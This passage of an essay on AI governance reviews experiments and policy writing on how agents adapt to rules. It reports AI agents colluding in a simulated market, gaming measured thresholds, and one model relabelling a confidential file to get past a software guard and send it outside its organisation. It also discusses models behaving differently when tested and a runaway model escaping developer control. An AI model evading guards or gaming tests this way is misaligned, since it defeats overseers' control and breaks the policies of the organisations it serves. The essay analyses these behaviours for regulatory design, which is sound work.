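The written prohibition made little difference on average. With GPT-5 Mini in both firms, the score even rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six combinations of models, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

The threat of punishment alone was not enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 enforced runs and issued 427 fines in all. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the gain. By Lin and colleagues' figures, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which would deter a firm only if it expected to be fined more than 56% of the time. If the fine were 100% of profit,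 a 20% chance would be enough. The forest limit in Colombia fell far short of this threshold because inspections were rare and fines were small.

The study's main weakness is that its collusion score measures concentration and specialisation, the same two things the program checked for. The notices to penalised firms also included an instruction to diversify across products. The results show that agents will change the behaviour a regulator measures when it fines them for it, but not that buyers were better off. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines.

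Firms can also collude without dividing the market. If both cut their output of both products by about 18% from the competitive level, their market shares would stay the same and the score would show no collusion. But the price would rise from 63 to 70, and each firm would earn about 1,582 instead of 1,444. The program also checked for sudden parallel moves, so it might have caught the cut as it happened, though a gradual one would be harder to detect. Nothing suggests the agents did this, but the score could not have revealed it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

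The researchers also chose the fines and credits by trying several versions in the same kind of market beforehand. This was sensible engineering, but it fitted the rules to the kind of market they were then tested in.

### A cap that became a suggestion

Rules can also change behaviour simply by giving participants a number. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first results from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. In one experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power. Each saw what all four tasks needed and made a single request. If the requests totalled more than 100, the system scaled them all down in proportion.

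In two versions of the experiment, the system counted no request above 30, and the versions differed only in whether the agents could see that number. A third version showed the number and added a short instruction to treat it as a ceiling and ask only for what the task needed. For each version, the table shows how many of the 256 agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30.

| The agent's goal | Cap hidden | Cap shown | Cap shown, with the instruction |
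|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own payoff | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Maximise everyone's total benefit | 2 | 16 | 0 |

An official who knew only how the allocation worked would have expected no change, because the limit was the same. But some agents apparently treated the visible cap as a suggested amount. Greed is a poor explanation, since the effect was larger among agents told to serve the group. Abdullah X compares it to anchoring, in which people's judgments shift towards a number they have just seen.

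The effect is real but small. Even in the group where it was largest, only 6% of the agents asked for exactly 30. Each game lasted only one round, so agents could not learn from the outcome, and the experiment cannot show whether more of them would have moved towards the cap over time.

Without a cap, telling GPT-4.1 Mini agents to maximise total benefit instead of their own payoff cut the group's efficiency from 99.7% to 82.5%. Some agents reasoned that serving the group justified asking for enough to cover the whole group's needs, and several did so at once. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as something to test again.

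POLIS also shows written rules reducing violations without enforcement, which seems to contradict the market experiment. An agent had to get work done on a confidential file and could send it to a specialist inside its own organisation or a more valuable one outside. Without a rule, it broke the organisation's policy in 46 of 384 cases. A brief written rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero.

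The two findings are compatible, because agents gave up much less by obeying in POLIS. An agent that asked for approval to use the outside specialist could still earn 9 points instead of 10, and the detailed rule listed the tricks that did not count as permission. In the market, a firm would lose about a fifth of its profit by giving up collusion, according to Lin and colleagues' figures. The notice also included an instruction to each agent to set quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit", which made its message less clear. Written rules can evidently work on AI agents when the rules are specific and the agents lose little by obeying.

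A software guard did worse than the detailed rule. It checked the file's permission label, which in some cases agents could change by converting or relabelling the file. Agents used this gap in 22 of the 96 cases where it was open. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 noticed that the policy blocked sending the file to the outside specialist, relabelled the file and sent it. This is avoidance in Kane's sense, since the guard approved every step. Abdullah X had built the gap on purpose and told the agents what the guard checked, but had not told them to look for a way round it. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 cases, and two of the four models never used the gap. A second guard, which tracked the file's original restriction, blocked every attempt.

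### Agents that choose their own leaders

The market and POLIS experiments gave agents fixed rules and a fixed authority, whereas Mukhopadhyay and colleagues let agents choose whom to obey. In their model, the threat of leaving restrains leaders only in fairly small groups. The model also implies a minimum group size. In their simulations, an agent on its own lost 1 unit each round. A group shared that loss equally, but each ordinary member lost another 0.6 by giving up control. The ordinary member of a pair therefore lost 1.1 and would have done better alone. In a group of three, each ordinary member lost 0.93, so joining was worthwhile.

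A leader could take 0.4 a round from any member, who would then have to leave at the end of the five-round period. With these numbers, the threat of losing a member should deter a leader in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five leaders for everyone to belong to a group where the threat worked.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five matched pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents using GPT-6 Luna. One simulation in each pair began with a single leader in charge of everyone, and the other began with all the agents on their own. Each simulation had 20 periods, and between periods agents could leave, join another group or offer to lead. The researchers counted a period as polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven agents.

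| | Began with one leader | Began with no leader |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of the time that members were being exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres of authority emerged in every simulation, but they did not last. Groups grew because larger groups were cheaper to belong to. Their leaders then exploited them, members left, and new groups formed. In simulations that began with one leader in charge, leaders took more than the total gains, so members as a whole would have been better off alone.

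"Polycentric" is too strong a word here, because agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of three to seven, and a period with two such groups could also contain a much larger one. Agents could choose among several leaders, but this clearly did not make the leaders accountable.

A likely reason is that leaders could replace the members they lost. In the model, a member who leaves is gone for good, but in the simulations other agents could join, and those who had left could often return. To test whether the choice of AI model mattered, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave the same decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model than Luna. Sol began exploiting someone in 41.8% of the 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol did so, Luna mostly explained its choice by the future harm of losing members, while Sol mostly explained that others would take their place.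 An AI's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice, but Sol's reasoning was sound for an environment where members could be replaced.

Luna and Sol both began exploiting others more often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But even in groups of three to seven, where the threat of leaving should have been enough to prevent exploitation, Luna began exploiting someone in 20.8% of decisions and Sol in 31.5%.

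These results do not show that AI agents are exploitative by nature. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment", a neutral phrase that gave agents little reason to see it as wrong. Sol also only judged situations that Luna's choices had produced, and a population of Sol agents might have behaved differently once members learned what to expect from each other.

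### Tests that do not answer back

Any rule for AI systems depends on some method of judging what they do, and that method may stop working too. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco call this the measurement trap in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). It is Goodhart's law applied to AI oversight. Developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, so systems get better at the tests without necessarily becoming safer or more useful. Sometimes the questions leak into the training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it disclosed that this had happened with several standard benchmarks.

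They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions only while they ran. People at Volkswagen deliberately chose to cheat, but an AI system might adapt to a test without anyone telling it to. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Gasser and colleagues overstate the speed of this when they write that a model's performance "immediately" evolves in response to evaluation. Performance evolves only if someone trains the model on the results, or on something similar, or chooses between versions by their scores. A test that developers never see and never use for training should therefore decay much more slowly. The essay offers no new data on how fast benchmarks decay, and its claim that all benchmarks must decay under enough pressure is hard to test.

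A benchmark can also mislead even when nobody has gamed it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that a fixed test does not respond when a system improves, while customers, competitors and regulators do. They use the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the difference between a system's performance on past data and its performance once others have adapted to it.

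Lin and colleagues' market can illustrate this. Suppose a developer tests a pricing agent on old records in which the rival made none of product A. The agent's best choice is to make 60 units, which earns 1,800. In the real market, the rival sees a price of 70 and starts making 20 units. The price falls to 60 and the agent earns 1,200. The test overstated the agent's earnings by 50%, even though it was accurate about the past and the agent did not change.

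This is close to Lucas's argument, with an AI system in place of a government policy. Trivedi and colleagues add that the harder a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the faster others will change that behaviour. That is plausible for a profitable trading strategy, but they do not measure this effect.

An AI system could be made to predict how others will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues object that a widely used system creates situations with no precedent in the data, and that people may also react to the prediction. Both difficulties are real, but prediction can still be possible. For example, Lucas worked out in advance how firms would respond to a tax credit, although he had to assume that they understood the pattern behind it.

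Trivedi and colleagues want tests in which the other participants adapt to the system being tested. Designers of such tests must decide how quickly those participants learn and how far ahead they think, choices that a fixed benchmark doesn't require. Two laboratories that decided differently could give the same system very different scores.

### How far the results carry

Simulated agents are poor substitutes for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine language models with human players in repeated games of cooperation. As its title suggests, a group of models can reach a realistic level of cooperation without its members deciding as people do. This matters for research on rules because a new rule may affect the decisions that models get wrong. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a comparison of models with 20 datasets on human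 behaviour, in which even the best models matched people only modestly.

These experiments are even weaker evidence about firms. An agent told to act as a company's production strategist has no shareholders, lawyers or friends in government. It could not have redesigned its chips, as Nvidia did, or gone to its politicians, as Mawelle's net owners did. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes another simplification, which is that in most of these studies a single program applies the rules faithfully. It cannot be bribed, and it does not become lax about issuing fines.

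The evidence is more direct for AI agents themselves, since they are the participants the rules would govern. But 30 copies of one model share the same training and may all make the same mistake, so a large simulation can contain less information than its size suggests. Models also differ widely. If Abdullah X had tested only GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the main study, the guard with the gap would have looked perfect.

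Designers also can't count on more capable models to behave better. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes one in which reasoning models often avoided joining a group that could punish them and free-rode on others' contributions, while some simpler models joined and cooperated. Together with Sol's greater readiness to exploit, these results suggest that a rule tested on one generation of models needs to be tested again on the next. Most of the models in the market and POLIS experiments were small or inexpensive, and much stronger ones are already in use.

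Some researchers have begun to let agents make the rules as well. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a simulated fishery proposed laws as short computer programs and voted on them. Making laws this way raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive.

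None of the market, POLIS or delegation experiments tested whether participants adapt faster than rule-makers revise their rules. Agents in the market and delegation simulations could change their behaviour between rounds, but the researchers kept the fines, limits and membership terms fixed.

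## Designing rules that expect adaptation

Outside such experiments, rule-makers can plan for adaptation. They can write broader rules, review them more often or share the work of enforcing them. Each method creates new weaknesses, and the hardest decision is how easy a rule should be to change.

### Purposes and proxies

Legislators can state a rule's purpose in its text. Courts then have grounds to interpret unclear wording against a company that obeys the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends this for AI laws that use compute thresholds. New York's law, for example, leaves it unclear whether a distilled model's compute total includes the computation used to train its teacher model. If the law stated that the threshold is a proxy for dangerous capabilities, a court would have a reason to include the teacher's computation.

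There is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, as the article concedes, although courts have relied on them in several important cases. A clause is less useful when a law has two purposes, as the 1992 law on recording devices does, because each side can cite the one it prefers. Purpose clauses also make it harder for companies to know in advance what the law requires.

Another option is broader wording. In 1998 Congress banned the distribution of any technology, product, service or device designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. Congressman Howard Coble, one of the law's architects, said the ban targeted "black boxes", such as those used to unscramble cable television. Pirates shared free software instead, but the wording covered that too, so the ban survived the kind of change that had defeated the recording law. It also went further than its drafters had expected. Courts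 applied it even to links to websites that offered the programs, which created a conflict with free speech.

Lawmakers can also combine several proxies. The first American chip controls covered only chips that met both of two tests, so Nvidia escaped them with chips that failed just one. A rule that covers anything meeting at least one of several tests is harder to escape, but it catches more harmless cases. If three independent tests each wrongly cover 5% of harmless models, a law that applies to any model meeting at least one of them will wrongly cover about 14%.

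### Reviews and expiry dates

California already requires a yearly review of the definitions in SB 53. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser want regulators to keep learning in this way for as long as a rule is in force. They reject the choice between regulating AI now, perhaps with the wrong aims, and waiting until its effects are clear. In the early days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. AI regulators may make similar mistakes, so they need ways to collect evidence, adjust their rules and improve how they learn. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit this is difficult, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions prefer not to reopen it.

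American agencies often treat scheduled reviews as a formality, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, though such reviews often work well in other countries.

An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers to revisit a rule, because the rule lapses unless they renew it. But it helps the rule's opponents, who only need to block the renewal. Companies may also put off long-term investments as the date approaches. For example, a developer that expects a security rule to lapse in a year has little reason to design a new data centre around it.

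Frequent revision can also do harm. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) simulated a government that repeatedly adjusted a tax credit for investment. It estimated how firms behaved, chose the credit that looked best, and estimated again after firms responded. In one version, the economy improved for the first two rounds but deteriorated after the third, and the final policy was worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the economy's swings grew larger with every round. The process usually settled down, but whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that worked better. Their government treated firms' latest behaviour as fixed, the same mistake made by the examiner who kept refitting her pass mark.

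### Rules as experiments

Rule-makers can learn more by treating each change as an experiment. Ostrom takes this view in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, citing Campbell. Field studies had identified 27 types of rule about who may use a shared resource and over 100 about how people may harvest it. Nobody could calculate the best combination in advance, so she thought rule-makers had to tinker. They will learn more if they say beforehand what they expect a change to do, measure the result and compare it with results in a place that kept the old rule.

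There are too few frontier developers to divide into large groups for such a comparison. But a regulator could choose at random which of a company's AI agents receive extra monitoring, plant fake attacks among those agents and the rest, and compare how many the monitors catch in each group.

A trial can mislead if it ends too soon. The Colombian forest limit would have looked like a success after its first three rounds. Participants who know about a trial may also behave well until it is over, and Campbell's law applies to whatever the regulator measures. Regulators can't use a trial to compare how well two rules prevent catastrophes, because nobody can wait to see which rule leads to more of them. They have to study near misses instead, and they depend on companies to report them.

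### Backup and help from the governed

Ostrom uses simple arithmetic to argue for several authorities. If every change of rule has a one-in-ten chance of failing, a single authority will fail along a whole coast one time in ten. If three independent authorities each govern one stretch, the chance that all three fail at once is one in 1,000. (Her article gives one in 100, which is the figure for two authorities.)

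However, the chance that at least one of the three fails is 27%. That may be acceptable on a coast, where the other fisheries survive, but not if one country's mistake with an AI model can harm everyone. Three authorities are more useful if all of them must approve the same model, because a dangerous model then gets through only if they all miss it. Even then, each may become careless because it relies on the others. If each misses half of the dangerous models, independently of the others, together they will miss 12.5%, which is worse than one careful authority that misses 10%.

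Authorities can also divide the work between them. In Maine, groups of lobster fishers called harbour gangs control who may fish from each harbour, while the state protects breeding lobsters. In the late 1920s, stocks were very low and many fishers were breaking the rules. The state backed up local enforcement, partly by threatening to close the fishery, and by the late 1930s stocks had recovered. In the 1990s, the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water to police 6,800 lobster fishers and its other fisheries. The gangs did much of the remaining policing, but they also secretly destroyed the gear of fishers who strayed into their territory.

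AI developers, like fishers, know things that a distant official does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to a company that its employees have, and commits Anthropic to doing so whether or not its rivals do. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

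Kane's examples of avoidance also come from banking, so placing supervisors inside a company does not guarantee that they will prevent it. Evaluators who work among a company's staff may come to share their outlook, and those who need the company's permission to be there may hesitate to criticise it. A law could reduce this danger by letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators. Developers could still supply evidence and comment on draft rules without having the final say on either.

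### Threats that nobody believes

None of this helps if participants expect officials to back down. Kydland and Prescott showed that this expectation can be reasonable even when officials are competent and want what is best for society. They call a policy consistent if officials choose the best action at each point, taking past decisions as given. The best overall plan is often inconsistent because, once people have acted on it, officials would do better to abandon it. Economists call this time inconsistency.

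Kydland and Prescott's example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build there anyway, and the government then puts up the levees.

The same thing can happen to an AI regulator. Suppose it announces that any developer that lacks strong protection against theft by a certain date must withdraw its models for a year. The costs below are invented.

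| Developer | Regulator | Cost to developer | Cost to public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests in security | Does nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Does not invest | Enforces the withdrawal | 100 | 50 |
| Does not invest | Forgives | 0 | 30 |

If the developer believes the threat, it will spend 20 to avoid losing 100, and the regulator will never have to carry it out. But if the developer ignores the threat, forgiving it leaves the public with a risk of theft that costs 30. Enforcing the rule costs 50, because hospitals and businesses that rely on the models lose them. A regulator that chooses the better outcome will forgive. The developer can work this out beforehand, so it doesn't invest.

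A rival that believed the threat has spent 20 for nothing, like the companies that prepared for the EU's postponed rules on high-risk AI.

In this example, developers will invest if they think the chance of enforcement is above 20%, so the regulator does not need them to be certain that it will act. Enforcing the rule once costs the public 20 more than forgiving, but saves 30 if it persuades the next developer to invest. A regulator that expects even one more case may therefore benefit from being strict, provided its officials care about what happens after they leave.

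A smaller penalty may work better. A fine of 30 would cost the developer more than the security does, and developers would have good reason to expect it because imposing it would cost the public very little. This is another argument for the modest first penalties that Elinor Ostrom found in lasting institutions.

Governments do sometimes take such disruptive steps, as the US Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But as more people depend on a model, withdrawing it becomes more disruptive, and the threat to do so becomes less believable.

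### Rules that outlive their conditions

Kydland and Prescott recommended making rules hard to change. They suggested that Congress set the rules for taxes, spending and money by law, and that any change take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when officials broke them.

A two-year delay can leave an AI rule outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶ by the end of the delay, so it would no longer cross California's threshold. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the old American export limit on computer speed stayed in force for nearly seven years after it had stopped serving its purpose.

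An exception for emergencies helps only if people can agree on what an emergency is. In a race between AI companies or countries, almost any advance by a rival could count as one.

The reason for changing a rule matters more than how often it changes. A regulator should be able to revise a rule because new technology has made it pointless, but not because developers have ignored it. However, developers who ignored the rule will say that technology made it pointless, and they may know more about the technology than the regulator does.

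### Ways to be bound and still revise

A fixed procedure for revision can partly separate these two reasons. It sets out who may change a rule, what evidence they need and how much notice they must give, and it can limit changes to future conduct. The regulator in the example could then relax its security rule for next year without excusing a developer that broke it this year, as long as a court or another body set the penalty. Such procedures are often slow, and every stage is an opportunity to lobby. American agencies can sometimes put a rule into force at once and consult the public afterwards, but companies may challenge this in court.

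Lawmakers can also agree in advance what will trigger a change. For example, a law could halve its compute threshold if an official test found that models below the threshold had a specified dangerous ability. Lawmakers would decide this before anyone knew which company it would hurt. But as with Anthropic's old promise to pause, a company that stands to lose from the change has a reason not to report a positive result, so someone else should run the test. Triggers also protect only against dangers that lawmakers foresaw, much as communities that have adapted to familiar shocks can be exposed to new ones.

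*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a rule that caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns about the dangers, both from use of the technology and from waiting. The paper proves that this cap gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however much more it stands to gain from success than society does. It is also the only time-consistent rule with that guarantee, meaning that at every point the cap is where the regulator would want it.

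A speed limit is like a ban on building houses on the flood plain, which is easier to stick to than a later refusal to build levees. It acts before people come to depend on the technology. However, the proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has gone, that the company never exceeds the cap and that nobody can lobby to raise it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a speed limit in Amodei's plan for a federal AI law, which is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Much of that work would happen inside companies, where a regulator could see it only with the kind of access Amodei wants evaluators to have.

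### Promises that depend on others

Some commitments bind a company or country only if others are bound too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. In Amodei's plan, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators unconditionally, but common limits on the pace of progress depend on agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually among governments worldwide. He adds that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support.

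In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms would restrain each other without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back. If it is intermediate, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

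The firms in this model tolerate a lot of danger. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. If the risk is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that both firms are better off racing unless the chance of disaster is above about 10% a year. The firms accept this much risk because they count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Restraint is even harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

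In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race also responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Restraint that depends on a rival's restraint can therefore break down after a single unsafe choice, especially if that choice puts one side ahead.

A pledge could protect the first company to sign by taking effect only once companies with, say, 80% of the industry's computing power had joined. A threshold of 100% would let any one company block the pledge, but if the threshold were too low, companies that hadn't joined could overtake those that had.

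Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that a slowdown in the United States alone would be too short, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international agreement, and resume slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Unlike Amodei's limits, which take effect only after others agree, this plan starts with restraint and ends it if others refuse. That sends a stronger signal, but the United States would lose more if nobody followed.

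### Worth joining and worth obeying

A company that can stay outside an agreement needs a reason to join as well as a reason to obey. But a penalty that deters cheating may also discourage honest companies from joining if they fear a false accusation.

Suppose membership is worth 50 to a developer because it gives access to a large market. Obeying the rules costs 20. A member that secretly breaks them avoids that cost and gains another 30 by getting ahead of its rivals. Inspectors catch half of the cheats but also fine 5% of honest members.

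| Developer's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Joins and obeys | 30 − 5% of the fine |
| Joins and cheats | 80 − 50% of the fine |
| Stays out | 0 |

Any fine between about 111 and 600 makes honest membership the best choice. If inspectors wrongly fined 20% of honest members, the fine would have to exceed 167 to deter cheating but stay below 150 to make joining worthwhile, so no fine could do both. The same problem arises if a smaller market makes membership worth only 25, because honest developers will then stay out unless the fine is below 100, which is too low to deter cheating. Better inspections deter cheating and encourage honest developers to join, whereas a larger fine deters cheating but discourages honest developers from joining.

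*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats the same problem more formally, by modelling companies that decide whether to pay a fee to enter a market. Its rules work through expected gains and losses and do not physically stop anyone from releasing a model, so they depend on companies acting rationally. The paper also warns that companies may combine evidence in ways that exploit inconsistencies in a rule, and that a regulator who tries to forbid this may end up refusing a licence to a company that complied.

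### Which oversight weakens first

Some writers on AI governance argue that all forms of oversight weaken as AI improves, but at different speeds. On this view, testing weakens quickly because the range of things a model might do grows faster than testers can cover it. Liability also weakens quickly, because harm becomes harder to trace to a particular person's decision. Controls on computing power last longer, because chips are physical objects that officials can count.

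The record does not fit this ranking very well. The export limit on computer speed applied to physical machines, yet clusters made it pointless within a decade. Compute thresholds may also become pointless. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that developers are turning to ways of improving models other than scaling up pretraining, the initial phase of training on large amounts of data. That shift undermines rules that treat the scale of pretraining as a bottleneck.

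Computing power is still easy to measure, but it may be an increasingly poor indicator of what a model can do, so regulators need a different measure. Tests of dangerous abilities measure something that matters, but they are becoming less reliable and need to be improved. It is therefore misleading to treat the two problems as degrees of the same decline.

AI can also strengthen oversight, as Anthropic's automated search for holes in its classifiers suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their practices after the incidents of 2026, so self-regulation has not simply weakened as competition grew. Nobody seems to have tracked several kinds of oversight on the same AI systems over time, so any ranking of them is mostly guesswork. For now, it would be more useful to decide in advance what would show that each kind had stopped working, such as a fall in the share of planted attacks that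 a monitor catches.

### Preparing for failure together

Oversight may fail before anyone notices that it has weakened. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and don't adequately cover how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, if a model copied itself out of its developer's control but couldn't improve itself, developers, cloud providers and officials might discuss what to do for the first time during the crisis.

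Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. Each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and participants would practise the plans in exercises. Organisations could also put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions set out in their plans were met.

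A company can make a promise more believable by posting a bond that it loses if it breaks the promise. Suppose a cloud provider has promised to cut off a runaway model, and doing so would cost it 40 in lost business. With a bond of 50, breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it. But the bond works only if the provider believes the authority would take the money, even from a company whose help it may need in the crisis.

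Other fields already have similar arrangements. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks quickly, and nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents. Mengesha acknowledges that countries' ability to carry out the health rules has lagged behind their formal commitments, but sees this as a reason to start early. The registry could begin with a few companies or two countries, without waiting for a global agreement.

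The evidence that exchanging plans would improve the response is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a dangerous threshold lay. By exchanging plans, players would learn what others intended, but not where the threshold was. The commons experiments are better evidence, because talking helped players cooperate.

Mengesha also lists ways the registry could fail. Its scenarios could be too narrow, companies could file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and industry or officials could gain control over the choice of scenarios. People might also mistake a complete set of plans for real preparation.

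A good plan for containing AI accidents could also encourage developers to take more risks, just as levees encourage building on flood plains by making it safer. Developers would have less reason to take those risks if they had to pay for the response to an accident and for the harm they caused.
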